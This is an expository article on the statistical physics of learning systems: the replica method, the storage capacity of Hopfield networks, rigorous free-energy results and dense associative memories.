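# Statistical mechanics of Hopfield networks, teacher-student learning and Boltzmann machine reconstruction

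## Learning systems as physical systems

Statistical mechanics derives the behaviour of large bodies, such as magnets and gases, from the probabilities of the states of their parts. Since the early 1980s physicists have also applied it to learning systems. A network of neurons that are either on or off resembles a magnet whose atoms point either up or down, and the couplings between neurons correspond to the magnetic forces between atoms. For simple enough networks, physicists can use this resemblance to calculate how many patterns a network can store or how many examples a learner needs, with results that are exact in the limit of infinitely many neurons or weights.

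The three families of models took shape within a few years. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns as states of low energy and recovers one of them from a damaged copy. In 1985 David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski introduced the Boltzmann machine, a network of noisy neurons whose learning rule adjusts the couplings until the training examples become probable states. In the same year Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky applied the theory of disordered magnets to Hopfield's network. Dehghani points out in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) that the well-known limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron comes from their work, not from the 1982 paper. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner reversed the question and computed the volume of all weights that store a given set of patterns. Her method also applies to student networks that learn from a teacher network.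 Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in its *Press release* (2024), traced Hopfield's network to the physics of atomic spins and the Boltzmann machine to statistical physics.

### Energy, temperature and probability

A spin is a variable that takes the value +1 or −1, and N spins have 2^N possible configurations. An energy function E assigns a number to each configuration s. At temperature T, the Boltzmann distribution gives that configuration the probability

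P(s) = e^(−E(s)/T) / Z,

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of e^(−E(s)/T) over all configurations. As T approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the configurations of lowest energy. At very high T all configurations become equally likely. In a network of neurons, T measures the noise in their switching.

Z is the normalizing constant, and most of the theory consists of computing its logarithm. The free energy is −T ln Z, and its derivatives give the average energy, the entropy and the average state of the spins.

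The same formula covers learning if the configuration is a list of weights and the energy is the error on the training data. At low temperature, the distribution concentrates on the weights that fit the data best. The formula also covers Bayesian inference, as Krzakala and Zdeborová show in *Statistical Physics Methods in Optimization and Machine Learning* (2024). If the energy is minus the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood, and T = 1, the Boltzmann distribution is the posterior and Z is the probability of the observed data.

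### The uniform magnet

The simplest model with a phase transition is a magnet in which every spin interacts equally with every other:

E = −(1/2N) Σ sᵢsⱼ, summed over all i and j.

In the model, the energy is lower when two spins agree. According to Loureiro's *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning* (2024), Pierre Weiss introduced the model in 1907 to explain Pierre Curie's finding that magnets lose their magnetism when heated.

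The energy depends on the spins only through their average, the magnetization m, because the double sum equals (Nm)². Hence E = −Nm²/2. The probability of a given m is the Boltzmann weight e^(Nm²/2T) times the number of configurations with that m, divided by Z. That number is a binomial coefficient, and for large N it grows as e^(N S(m)), where

S(m) = −[(1+m)/2] ln[(1+m)/2] − [(1−m)/2] ln[(1−m)/2]

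is the entropy per spin. So the probability of m is proportional to e^(Nφ(m)), with φ(m) = S(m) + m²/2T. The free energy per spin at fixed m is −Tφ(m), and its minimum lies where φ has its maximum. Setting the derivative of φ to zero gives

m/T = ½ ln[(1+m)/(1−m)].

The right-hand side is the inverse hyperbolic tangent of m, and therefore

m = tanh(m/T).

At T = 2, the curve tanh(m/2) has slope ½ at the origin and meets the line m only at zero, so about half the spins point each way. The factor N in the exponent makes this nearly certain in a large magnet. With 10,000 spins, m = 0.1 is roughly 10⁻¹¹ times as probable as m = 0.

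At T = 0.5 the slope at the origin is 2, and two more solutions appear. One can find them by inserting a guess on the right-hand side and repeatedly feeding the result back in. Starting from 0.1, the sequence is 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94, and it converges to 0.958, so about 98 spins in 100 point the same way. By symmetry, −0.958 is also a solution. Zero still solves the equation, but it is now a minimum of φ, and any small deviation from it grows.

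Near m = 0, φ(m) is ln 2 + (m²/2)(1/T − 1) plus smaller terms. The change happens at T = 1, where the coefficient of m² changes sign.

### Continuous and first-order transitions

Magnetization is the order parameter of this model, the averaged quantity that distinguishes the two phases. As T falls below 1, it grows from zero without a jump (at T = 0.99 it is about 0.17), and physicists call such a transition continuous, or second-order. The repeated substitution above converges more slowly the closer T is to 1.

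In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. An external field h, which adds −h Σ sᵢ to the energy, produces such a transition in the same magnet. The equation for the magnetization becomes m = tanh((m + h)/T). At T = 0.5, the most probable magnetization jumps from 0.958 to −0.958 when h changes from slightly positive to slightly negative.

A real magnet may not follow at once, because the old state survives as a local minimum of the free energy, called a metastable state. The time to leave it grows exponentially with N. The local minimum vanishes only when the opposing field reaches about 0.27. At weaker opposing fields, the magnetization depends on how the experimenter prepared the sample. Krzakala and Zdeborová link this behaviour closely to algorithmic hardness in inference problems, where the state with the lowest free energy may hold the right answer while a practical algorithm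 stays in a metastable state that does not.

### Random data and the typical case

Unlike the energy of a uniform magnet, the energy of a learning system depends on data, either stored patterns or training examples. Theorists model the data as quenched disorder, meaning random numbers that are drawn once and then held fixed while the neurons or weights fluctuate. Each data set therefore has its own partition function.

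The details of the draw hardly matter in a large system. For the uniform magnet with a random field of variance Δ added to every spin, Krzakala and Zdeborová prove that the variance of (ln Z)/N is at most Δ/(T²N). With Δ = T = 1 and 10,000 spins, the standard deviation is at most 0.01. Physicists call such a quantity self-averaging because its value in one large sample is close to its average over all samples.

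We must average ln Z rather than take the logarithm of the average of Z, because exponentially rare draws can dominate the average of Z while having almost no effect on the average of ln Z. Suppose that Z equals e^N for almost every draw, but e^(3N) for a fraction e^(−N) of draws. For large N, the average of Z is then about e^(2N), far larger than its value in almost every draw, whereas the average of (ln Z)/N stays close to 1.

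Unlike the worst-case bounds common in the mathematics of learning, a typical-case result of this kind need not hold for every data set of a given size. No classifier can fit a data set that contains the same input twice with opposite labels, so a guarantee covering all data sets cannot include a perfect fit to even two examples. For two random inputs of 1,000 spins, the chance of such a coincidence is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the typical-case calculation leaves it out. The calculation can therefore give an exact number where a worst-case bound gives a pessimistic one. However, this number applies only to the assumed distribution of data, here random spins, which photographs and sentences do not follow.

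These calculations are feasible because very few quantities remain after averaging over the data. A simple classifier's output depends on a weighted sum of the input's components. If the inputs are Gaussian, the sum is Gaussian too, and the covariances between the sums for different weight vectors are, up to scaling, the overlaps between those vectors. Loureiro uses this to replace an average over thousands of dimensions with one over a handful. The number of weight vectors with given overlaps is again exponential in N, so one set of overlaps dominates, just as one value of m dominates in the magnet.

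A network with a few hidden units can be described with a few overlaps between units. When the number of hidden units grows with the input size, however, the calculation in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) starts from an infinite family of overlaps and has to reduce it to proceed.

### The replica method in four steps

The average of a logarithm is hard to compute, while the average of a power is often easy. The replica method exploits this. Sam Edwards proposed it in the 1970s and credited the idea to the mathematician Marc Kac. Coolen (2019), in *The replica method and its applications in biomedical modelling and data analysis*, works it out for a network that stores one pattern ξ against a background of random couplings:

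J_ij = (J₀/N) ξᵢξⱼ + (J/√N) z_ij.

Here J₀ sets the strength of the memory, J sets the strength of the background, and the z_ij are independent Gaussian random variables with mean 0 and variance 1.

The first step is to copy the system. For small n, Zⁿ is close to 1 + n ln Z, so the average of ln Z is the limit of (average of Zⁿ − 1)/n as n goes to zero. When n is a whole number, Zⁿ is the partition function of n copies of the system, or replicas, that share the same couplings and do not interact with one another.

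Next comes the average over the disorder. Each z_ij appears in an exponential, and the Gaussian average of e^(xz) is e^(x²/2). For every pair of neurons this leaves a factor

exp[(J²/2T²N)(Σₐ sᵢᵃsⱼᵃ)²],

where a runs over the copies. The random numbers have gone. In exchange the copies now interact, since the square multiplies spins of different copies.

The third step introduces the overlaps. Summed over all pairs of neurons, those factors depend on the spins only through q_ab = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢᵃsᵢᵇ, the overlap between copies a and b. The memory term depends only on mₐ = (1/N) Σᵢ ξᵢsᵢᵃ, the overlap of copy a with the stored pattern. Apart from minor factors, the average of Zⁿ becomes an integral over these few variables of

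exp N[(J₀/2T) Σₐ mₐ² + (J²/4T²) Σₐ,ᵦ q_ab² + S],

where the second sum runs over all pairs of copies and S is the entropy per neuron of n copies with those overlaps.

Finally, because N multiplies the whole exponent, the integral is governed by its saddle point, where all derivatives of the exponent vanish. To find that point one guesses that all copies are alike, with mₐ = m for every copy and q_ab = q for every two different copies. Letting n go to zero then leaves two equations:

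m = average over z of tanh[(J₀m + J√q z)/T],

q = average over z of tanh²[(J₀m + J√q z)/T],

with z a single Gaussian number. Without the random background (J = 0, J₀ = 1) the first equation is that of the uniform magnet. With it, there are three kinds of solution. At high temperature m and q are both zero and the neurons fire at random. When the background dominates at low temperature, q is positive but m is zero, which means that the neurons freeze into a state unrelated to the memory. This is the spin-glass phase, after the disordered magnetic alloys that first showed such freezing. When J₀ is large enough, m is positive as well and the network recalls the pattern.

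*Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning* (2026) still uses this method, with additional overlaps for the unlearning mechanism.

### When the copies are not alike

The last step assumes replica symmetry, which amounts to assuming that any two independent samples from the Boltzmann distribution with the same disorder have the same overlap q in the large-size limit. This seems harmless because the definition of Zⁿ treats all copies identically.

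This assumption can still be wrong. Setting J₀ = 0 in Coolen's network gives the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, which David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick solved in 1975 using the same assumption. Their solution had a negative entropy at low temperature, about −0.16 per spin at T = 0, which is impossible because the entropy of a system of spins is the logarithm of a number of configurations. David Thouless, who reviewed the work, objected, though not to the replica approach, according to the history *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique* (2022).

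In 1978 Jairo de Almeida and Thouless found the error. At a proper minimum, the matrix of second derivatives at the saddle point has no negative eigenvalues, but the symmetric solution fails this test throughout the spin-glass phase. The test is now the standard check on replica-symmetric results, and it can reveal an instability even where the entropy looks acceptable.

Parisi (2023), in *Nobel Lecture*, recounts how he corrected the negative entropy at T = 0. Others had already sorted the n copies into groups, with one overlap within groups and another between them, but they had taken the group size to be a whole number. Parisi let it lie between 0 and 1, which makes no sense for actual groups of copies but raised the entropy from −0.16 to −0.01. Subdividing the groups infinitely many times brought the entropy to zero and turned the order parameter from a number into a function q(x). Parisi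 recalls that the referee of the first paper thought the approach made no sense but the numbers were reasonable enough to publish. Physically, replica symmetry breaking means that the probable states have split into many separate clusters, so two samples may resemble each other closely or hardly at all.

### What counts as proof

Loureiro identifies two gaps in the derivation that remain even where replica symmetry holds. The derivation computes the average of Zⁿ for whole numbers n and then treats the result as valid for n near zero. It also takes N to infinity before taking n to zero, although the limits are defined in the opposite order. A replica result is therefore a well-founded conjecture until someone derives it another way.

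Such conjectures have a good record. *Introduction to Mean-Field Theory of Spin Glass Models* (2015) reports that Parisi's free energy for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model was rigorously proved two decades later. For the magnet with random fields, Krzakala and Zdeborová give a short, complete proof using a technique of Francesco Guerra's. One starts with non-interacting spins in a constant extra field m, then gradually replaces that field with the true interaction and tracks how the average of (ln Z)/N changes. The change consists of a known term, −m²/2T, and an error term proportional to the mean squared difference between the actual magnetization and m. Restricting the sum to configurations with magnetization m removes the error, and the replica formula follows exactly.

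Mathematicians have proved replica symmetry for two broad classes of learning problems, neither of which includes Hopfield's network. One is Bayes-optimal inference, in which the student knows the process that generated the data except for its parameters. The other is training with a convex error function, which has no separate local minima.

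## The Hopfield network and its capacity

The network in the replica calculation above stored one pattern against a background of random couplings. Hopfield's network stores p patterns, and while it recalls one, the other p − 1 form the background. Each pattern ξ^μ is a list of N values, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The load is α = p/N, the number of patterns per neuron.

The couplings follow the Hebb rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together:

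J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξᵢ^μ ξⱼ^μ, with J_ii = 0.

Each pattern adds 1/N to the coupling between two neurons if they agree in that pattern and subtracts 1/N if they differ. This rule is simple, but it stores far fewer random patterns than the best possible couplings, which can hold up to 2N.

To recall a pattern, one sets the neurons to a damaged copy of it and updates them one at a time. Neuron i takes the sign of its field hᵢ = Σⱼ J_ij sⱼ. With noise at temperature T, it instead takes the value +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2hᵢ/T)).

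Without noise, no update can raise the energy

E = −½ Σ J_ij sᵢsⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j.

Because J_ij = J_ji, the terms of the energy E that contain neuron i add up to −sᵢhᵢ. A neuron flips only if sᵢ and hᵢ have opposite signs, so each flip changes −sᵢhᵢ from +|hᵢ| to −|hᵢ| and lowers E by 2|hᵢ|. There are finitely many configurations, so the flips must end in a state whose energy no single flip can lower. The argument fails if all neurons update at once, because the network can then alternate between two states. Stiefvater, Müller and Kühn (1996), in *Averaging and finite-size analysis for disorder*, found that such cycles involve only a tiny fraction of the neurons.

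The energy can also be written in terms of the overlaps m_μ = (1/N) Σᵢ ξᵢ^μ sᵢ as E = −(N/2) Σ_μ m_μ² + p/2. A large overlap with any stored pattern therefore lowers the energy. The capacity depends on whether a local minimum still lies close to each pattern when many patterns are stored.

### Signal and crosstalk

Suppose that the network is exactly in pattern 1. Up to a correction of order 1/N, the field on neuron i multiplied by its correct value ξᵢ¹ is

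1 + (1/N) Σ ξᵢ¹ ξᵢ^μ ξⱼ^μ ξⱼ¹, summed over all μ ≥ 2 and j ≠ i.

The 1 is the signal, which keeps the neuron at its stored value. The sum is the crosstalk from the other patterns. It has about pN terms that are +1 or −1 at random, so after division by N it is approximately Gaussian with variance p/N = α. The neuron flips to the wrong value if the crosstalk is below −1. This happens with probability Q(1/√α), where Q(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x.

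With N = 1,000 and 100 patterns, 1/√α is 3.16 and an average of about 0.8 neurons take the wrong value in the first update. With 138 patterns, 1/√α falls to 2.69 and the average rises to about 3.6. The same estimate applies when the network repairs a damaged pattern. If 100 of the 1,000 bits are wrong, the overlap with the pattern is 0.8, so the signal drops from 1 to 0.8. With 100 patterns, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.316, and updating every neuron once leaves about 6 wrong bits.

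How many patterns can the network store without any error? For large x, Q(x) is close to e^(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)), so the expected number of wrong bits in one pattern is

N √(α/2π) e^(−1/2α).

Setting α = 1/(2 ln N) turns the exponential into 1/N and leaves √(α/2π), which tends to zero as N grows. A given pattern is therefore almost surely free of errors if p is at most N/(2 ln N), which is 72 patterns for N = 1,000. If all p patterns must be free of errors, pN bits must be correct instead of N, and the limit falls by about half.

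In the early 1980s this result seemed to conflict with Hopfield's. From simulations and a noise argument, Hopfield had concluded that the network works up to 0.1 to 0.2 patterns per neuron, whereas N/(2 ln N) becomes a vanishing fraction of N as N grows. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, reconciled the two. The limit N/(2 ln N) applies to perfect recall, while a capacity proportional to N is possible if a small fraction of errors is acceptable. At a fixed load α, the fraction of wrong bits is constant and can be tiny, but the number of wrong bits grows with N. At α = 0.05 the fraction is about four per million, so a network of 1,000 neurons would usually recall a pattern perfectly, and one of ten million neurons would make about 40 errors.

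### How errors feed back

The collapse at a load of α = 0.138 comes from the later updates. The one-update estimate does not capture it, and still gives an error of only 1.3% at α = 0.2. The neurons that went wrong are not a random sample, because each followed the crosstalk and so moved towards some of the other patterns. This increases the overlaps with those patterns, which strengthens the crosstalk and flips more neurons.

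The calculation of Amit and colleagues accounts for this feedback. They used the replica method and assumed replica symmetry, but the lecture notes *Associative Memory and the Hopfield Model* reach the same equations by following the signal and the crosstalk. When the network recalls one pattern at temperature T, three quantities describe its state:

m = average over z of tanh[(m + √(αr) z)/T],

q = average over z of tanh²[(m + √(αr) z)/T],

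r = q/[1 − (1−q)/T]².

Here z is again a standard Gaussian variable. The overlap m with the recalled pattern is also the strength of the signal. The parameter q is the square of each neuron's time-averaged state, averaged over all neurons, so it is 1 if every neuron is frozen and 0 if they all fluctuate freely around zero. The crosstalk has variance αr, so r is the factor by which feedback changes the noise variance from its initial value α.

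Apart from notation, the equations for m and q are those of the network with a random background. The equation for r is new. To derive it, take a pattern μ that the network is not recalling. Its small overlap m_μ adds a field ξᵢ^μ m_μ to every neuron, and the neurons respond by shifting towards that pattern. On average the response is (1−q)/T times m_μ, which gives

m_μ = η_μ + [(1−q)/T] m_μ,

where η_μ is the overlap that would exist by chance, with mean square q/N. Solving for m_μ divides the chance overlap by 1 − (1−q)/T. Squaring the result and adding up the αN patterns gives αr. If the load tends to zero, the crosstalk disappears and the first equation becomes that of the uniform magnet.

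At T = 0 the three equations reduce to one. As T falls, q approaches 1 while (1−q)/T approaches a finite number C, which measures how many neurons have a field so close to zero that a small push would flip them. With x = m/√(2αr), the overlap is m = erf(x), where erf(x) = 1 − 2Q(x√2), and

α = ½ [erf(x)/x − (2/√π) e^(−x²)]².

The right-hand side is zero at x = 0, rises to a maximum of 0.138 at x = 1.51 and then declines towards zero. Every load below the maximum therefore has two solutions, and the one with the larger overlap is stable. Loads above the maximum have no solution, and the overlap jumps from 0.967 to zero.

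Since a fraction (1 − m)/2 of the bits is wrong, the equations give these numbers of errors per 1,000 neurons:

| Patterns per 1,000 neurons | Wrong bits after one update | Wrong bits after settling | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.04 |
| 120 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.12 |
| 138 | 3.6 | 16 | 1.49 |

At 100 patterns, feedback hardly matters. At capacity, it raises the standard deviation of the crosstalk noise from 0.37 to 0.45 and lowers the signal from 1 to 0.967. The weaker signal alone would increase the number of wrong bits only from 3.6 to 4.6, so most of the increase to 16 comes from the stronger noise. Amit and colleagues give the error after the network settles as 1.5%, slightly below the 1.6% that follows from m = 0.967.

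### Retrieval states, mixtures and the spin glass

Besides the retrieval states, which are the local minima close to the patterns, the equations have a spin-glass solution with m = 0 at every load. At T = 0 its energy per neuron is −1/π − √(2α/π). A retrieval state has an energy close to −0.5 at every load up to capacity, where it is −0.5014. The pattern itself has energy −0.5, and changing some bits to fit the other patterns better lowers this slightly. At low load the retrieval states therefore have the lowest energy. According to Amit and colleagues, the spin-glass energy falls below theirs at α = 0.051.

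For α between 0.051 and 0.138, the retrieval states are only metastable. At α = 0.1, the spin-glass energy is about −0.57, well below −0.5. The memory still works because recall starts near a pattern, and the network would have to cross an energy barrier proportional to N to leave the retrieval state.

Below a load of 0.03, mixture states also appear. The simplest give each neuron the majority value of three patterns. Such a state agrees with each pattern in three quarters of the neurons, so its overlap with each is one half. When the load is very small, its energy is −0.375 per neuron, which is too high to be the global minimum. A network that starts between several patterns can still stop there. The patterns can enter with either sign, so 20 patterns allow 9,120 such mixtures of three. States that mix more patterns need lower loads and temperatures. In the limit of infinitely many patterns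 per mixture, their energy becomes −1/π, the value of the spin-glass state at vanishing load. Amit and colleagues take this as a sign that these states merge into the spin-glass phase.

Some noise in the neurons helps eliminate mixtures of patterns. At α = 0.02, mixtures of three patterns exist only below T = 0.14, whereas the retrieval states persist at higher temperatures.

The phase diagram has temperature T on one axis and load α on the other. Above T = 1 + √α, the neurons fluctuate freely. As the temperature falls below this line, the spin-glass state appears continuously. At a lower temperature, which depends on the load, the retrieval states appear with a jump in m and are at first metastable. If the load is below 0.051, further cooling leads to a first-order transition, below which the retrieval states have the lowest free energy. The temperature of this transition falls from 1 at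 vanishing load to 0 at α = 0.051. For loads between 0.051 and capacity, the spin-glass state still has the lowest free energy down to T = 0.

### Is the capacity really 0.138?

The equations assume replica symmetry, which fails throughout the spin-glass phase. In the retrieval states it fails only at extremely low temperatures, below about 0.001 at α = 0.1, where nearly all neurons are already frozen. The error makes the entropy negative by a small amount. At capacity, Amit and colleagues found an entropy per neuron of −0.0014 in the retrieval state and −0.07 in the spin-glass state, compared with −0.16 in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. They expected a correct treatment to raise the capacity slightly.

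For a time the correction looked larger than that. Early simulations by the same authors had given a capacity of about 0.145, with an uncertainty of 0.009, and a calculation by Crisanti, Amit and Gutfreund with one step of replica-symmetry breaking gave 0.144. In *Replica symmetry breaking in attractor neural network models*, Steffan and Kühn (1994) repeated the calculation but obtained 0.138186 with one step and 0.138187 with two, compared with 0.137905 under replica symmetry. Both groups used the same formula for the free energy, but Crisanti and colleagues minimized it by a random search, while Steffan and Kühn solved the equations for its stationary points. Steffan and Kühn also varied the group-size parameter freely and never found a capacity above 0.1382. Another physicist confirmed their results with separate software.

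The shape of the retrieval phase boundary also suggests a final value close to 0.1382. Under replica symmetry, the boundary bends back at low temperature, and the network stores slightly more patterns at T = 0.024 than at T = 0. A similar bend in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model disappears in Parisi's full solution. Steffan and Kühn conjecture that the bend disappears in the Hopfield model too, which would leave the capacity at T = 0 near the largest value on the replica-symmetric boundary, 0.13819.

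Later simulations with smaller error bars had still given 0.143 and 0.1455. Stiefvater and colleagues questioned how these results had been extrapolated to infinite N. They simulated networks of 1,024 to 5,120 neurons, starting each run in a stored pattern and recording the overlap once the network had settled. The results fell into two clusters, near 0.95 and near 0.3. Above capacity, the fraction of runs in the upper cluster should shrink exponentially with N. As with Z, a few unusual pattern sets can then dominate the average of this fraction, so one should average its logarithm. In their data, the choice of average mattered less than expected, and the choice of fitted curve mattered more. They obtained 0.141 ± 0.0015, which is closer to 0.1382 than the earlier simulations but still almost two standard errors above it.

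The cluster near 0.3 also shows that some trace of the pattern can remain when recall fails. The longer account by Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987), reports such remnants above capacity but does not treat them as useful recall. An overlap of 0.3 means that 35% of the bits are wrong. The equations give m = 0 because they describe states behind energy barriers proportional to N, while a simulation without noise can stop in any state where no single flip lowers the energy.

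### Proved lower bounds

Mathematicians have proved lower bounds on the capacity. Charles Newman proved in 1988 that an energy barrier surrounds every pattern at loads up to 0.056. For a suitable δ, every configuration that differs from a pattern in exactly δN neurons has an energy higher than the pattern's by at least a fixed multiple of N. A network that starts in the pattern and flips one neuron at a time would have to pass through one of these configurations to move farther away, which it cannot do because its energy never rises. It must therefore stop at a configuration that differs from the pattern in fewer than δN neurons. Dasha Loukianova raised the bound to 0.071, and Michel Talagrand to 0.08, according to the survey in Stojnic (2026), *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*.

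In *On the Critical Capacity of the Hopfield Model* (2000), Feng, Shcherbina and Tirozzi reached 0.113 with a weaker requirement. The energy wall around a pattern need only be higher than some configuration inside it, which may have a lower energy than the pattern. This guarantees a stable state near the pattern, but not that a network starting in the pattern will settle there. Their theorem holds wherever an explicit inequality is satisfied, which they checked numerically up to 0.113. For small loads they also derived the error fraction √(α/2π) e^(−1/2α) without the replica method.

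All these results are lower bounds, so they do not exclude retrieval above 0.138. The gap between 0.113 and 0.138 also remains.

### The free energy

*Hopfield Models as Generalized Random Mean Field Models* (Bovier and Gayrard, 1997) reviews the early results on the free energy. If p/N tends to zero, the free energy is that of the uniform magnet. Talagrand, and then Bovier and Gayrard, proved that the replica-symmetric solution is correct for a limited range of temperatures and small positive loads. Outside these cases, nobody had shown even that (ln Z)/N converges as N grows. The standard convergence proof for spin glasses relies on a convexity that the Hopfield energy lacks.

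Three papers changed this in October and November 2026. All three replace each pattern's squared overlap in the energy with a Gaussian hidden unit coupled to the neurons, which turns the network into a restricted Boltzmann machine.

In *The solution of the Hopfield model with Gaussian patterns*, Camilli, Contucci and Mingione (2026) treat patterns with Gaussian entries instead of ±1. They establish the limit and an explicit formula at every load and temperature, and will give the detailed proofs in another paper. They also show that replica symmetry fails everywhere below T = 1 + √α, so the spin-glass free energy of Amit and colleagues is only a bound there.

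However, a network with Gaussian patterns has no retrieval phase at any positive load. Rotating the set of patterns, which replaces each by a combination of all of them, changes neither the energy nor the probability of the set. Because of this symmetry, which ±1 patterns lack, no single pattern is special, and at equilibrium the largest overlap with any of them tends to zero.

*Existence of the Thermodynamic Limit for the Hopfield Model* (Barra and Durante, 2026) proves that, for ±1 patterns, the limit of (ln Z)/N exists at every positive load and every positive temperature, and that the energy of the lowest state also converges. The AI models Claude Opus 5.5 and ChatGPT Sol 6.1 generated the proofs under Barra and Durante's guidance. The main step keeps a finite number of ±1 patterns, those whose hidden units may become very large, and replaces all the others with Gaussian patterns. The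 paper does not give an explicit formula for the limit, and it leaves open how many ±1 patterns one must keep.

Ali, Boursier and colleagues (2026), in *Free Energy of the Hopfield Model*, showed that one is enough and derived the formula. Let F be the limit of (ln Z)/N, and let F_G(h) be the same limit for Gaussian patterns when one adds h Σ sᵢ to the exponent of the Boltzmann weight. Then

F = maximum over h of [F_G(h) − Th²/2], with h between 0 and 1/T.

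A change of variables turns the uniform field h into a field along the one retained pattern, so a maximum at positive h suggests that the network at equilibrium has a large overlap with a stored pattern. Computing F_G(h) requires a further maximization and a minimization over Parisi-type functions, as in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. This result is a theorem for all positive loads and temperatures and does not assume replica symmetry.

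Ali and colleagues prove only part of the phase diagram. They show that the maximum lies at h = 0 for T ≥ 1, and that F exceeds F_G(0) if the temperature is low enough and the load is below (π − 2)²/8π, about 0.052. At this load the spin-glass energy −1/π − √(2α/π) equals −0.5, so the theorem comes from nearly the same comparison that gave Amit and colleagues 0.051. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, since replica-symmetry breaking raises the energy of the spin glass. Ali and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that the region where F exceeds F_G(0) is the one with retrieval at equilibrium. Their account of where replica symmetry breaks is also unproved.

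### Why the formula does not give the capacity

A complete evaluation of F may not determine the capacity, because the states with the lowest free energy dominate the partition function. At α = 0.1, the retrieval states have an energy about 0.07 per neuron higher than the spin-glass states. For 1,000 neurons at T = 0.1, this difference alone gives each retrieval configuration a weight about 10⁻³⁰⁰ times that of a typical spin-glass configuration, and there are also more spin-glass configurations. The retrieval states could therefore vanish at α = 0.12 or at α = 0.15 without changing (ln Z)/N in the large-size limit.

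A metastable retrieval state might appear in the formula as a second, lower maximum at positive h, but the theorem equates F only with the highest one. To prove the capacity, one would have to restrict the partition function to configurations near one pattern and show that a barrier separates them from the rest, as the energy walls do at T = 0. Barra and Durante state that their result leaves the retrieval thresholds open.

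### Correlated patterns

All the results so far assume independent patterns, while real data contain many variants of the same thing. A common model starts from αN independent patterns, called archetypes, and makes M noisy examples of each. Each bit of an example matches the archetype with probability (1 + r)/2, where r now denotes the quality of the examples and not the crosstalk factor. The network succeeds if it settles near the archetype, even though the Hebb rule stores only the examples.

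The signal-to-noise argument shows when this is possible. When the network's state is an archetype, the signal on each neuron is Mr² on average. The examples of other archetypes add crosstalk with variance αM[1 + (M−1)r⁴], and the errors in the archetype's own examples add Mr²(1−r²) to this variance. With α = 0.1 and M = 20, examples with 10% of their bits wrong (r = 0.8) lead to about 3 errors per 1,000 neurons after one update, compared with 0.8 for storing the archetypes directly. If 25% of the bits are wrong, there are about 40 errors per 1,000 neurons. As M grows at fixed r, the squared signal-to-noise ratio approaches 1/α, its value for independent patterns, so enough examples can compensate for the errors in them.

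This estimate ignores feedback, which also determines the capacity. Stojnic therefore estimated the largest number of archetypes from the energy landscape around one of them, using a method that compares the random energies with simpler ones. The method gives an explicit estimate for every M and r, but it involves approximations and is not a proof. When r = 1, all examples of an archetype are identical and Stojnic's estimate reduces to the familiar 0.1379.

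Stojnic compared this estimate with simulations of 1,000 neurons that stored 2,000 examples in total and started at an overlap of 0.95 with an archetype. The estimate closely matched the observed boundary between success and failure for all values of r. An earlier method, based on the eigenvalues of the coupling matrix, was accurate for poor examples but deviated from the simulations as the examples became more alike.

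## Dense associative memories

The capacity of the Hopfield network grows only in proportion to N because its energy depends on the squares of the overlaps m_μ, which lets chance overlaps of about 1/√N with the other patterns add up to strong crosstalk. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield replaced the square with a higher power n:

E = −N Σ_μ m_μⁿ.

*Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) calls this model a dense associative memory. When n = 2, the model is the Hopfield network, apart from constants. When n = 3, the energy couples neurons in groups of three.

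Their smallest example has three neurons and four patterns, which are the rows of the truth table for "exclusive or". The third value in each row is +1 exactly when the first two differ. With n = 2, all eight configurations have the same energy, so the network stores nothing. With n = 3, the four patterns have lower energy than the other four.

### Why a higher power reduces crosstalk

Suppose again that the network is exactly in pattern 1. The field on a neuron, multiplied by the neuron's correct value and divided by n, is a signal of 1 plus a term ±m_μ^(n−1) from every other pattern μ. In a network of 100 neurons, a chance overlap of 0.1 contributes ±0.1 to this sum if n = 2 but only ±0.01 if n = 3, while the signal stays at 1.

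Chance overlaps are approximately Gaussian with variance 1/N, so the mean square of m_μ^(n−1) is (2n−3)!!/N^(n−1), where (2n−3)!! is the product of the odd numbers from 1 to 2n−3. With p patterns, the crosstalk has variance p(2n−3)!!/N^(n−1), which for n = 2 is the familiar p/N. Krotov and Hopfield require that a given bit be wrong with a probability below 1/N, and obtain an error-free capacity of about

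p = N^(n−1) / [2 (2n−3)!! ln N].

For N = 100, this gives about 11 patterns if n = 2, 360 if n = 3 and 7,200 if n = 4. Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues proved in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017) that a closely related model stores this many patterns.

If a few wrong bits are acceptable, the logarithm disappears and the capacity is α_n N^(n−1), where the constant α_n depends on n. Gardner derived this scaling with the replica method in 1987, and Horn and Usher derived it from probabilistic stability criteria in *Capacities of multiconnected memory models* (1988). Krotov and Hopfield obtained it from the crosstalk variance by allowing 0.5% of the bits to be wrong. For n = 2 their constant is 0.14, but it agrees with the Hopfield model's 0.138 only because they chose 0.5%, since their estimate leaves out feedback.

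Mimura, Sumikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Dense Associative Memory*, followed the updates over time. They found that for n ≥ 3 the variance of the crosstalk no longer depends on the overlap with the recalled pattern. If one also neglects the influence of a neuron's own earlier states, the overlap changes from one update to the next according to

m_new = erf( m^(n−1) / √(2 (2n−3)!! α_n) ).

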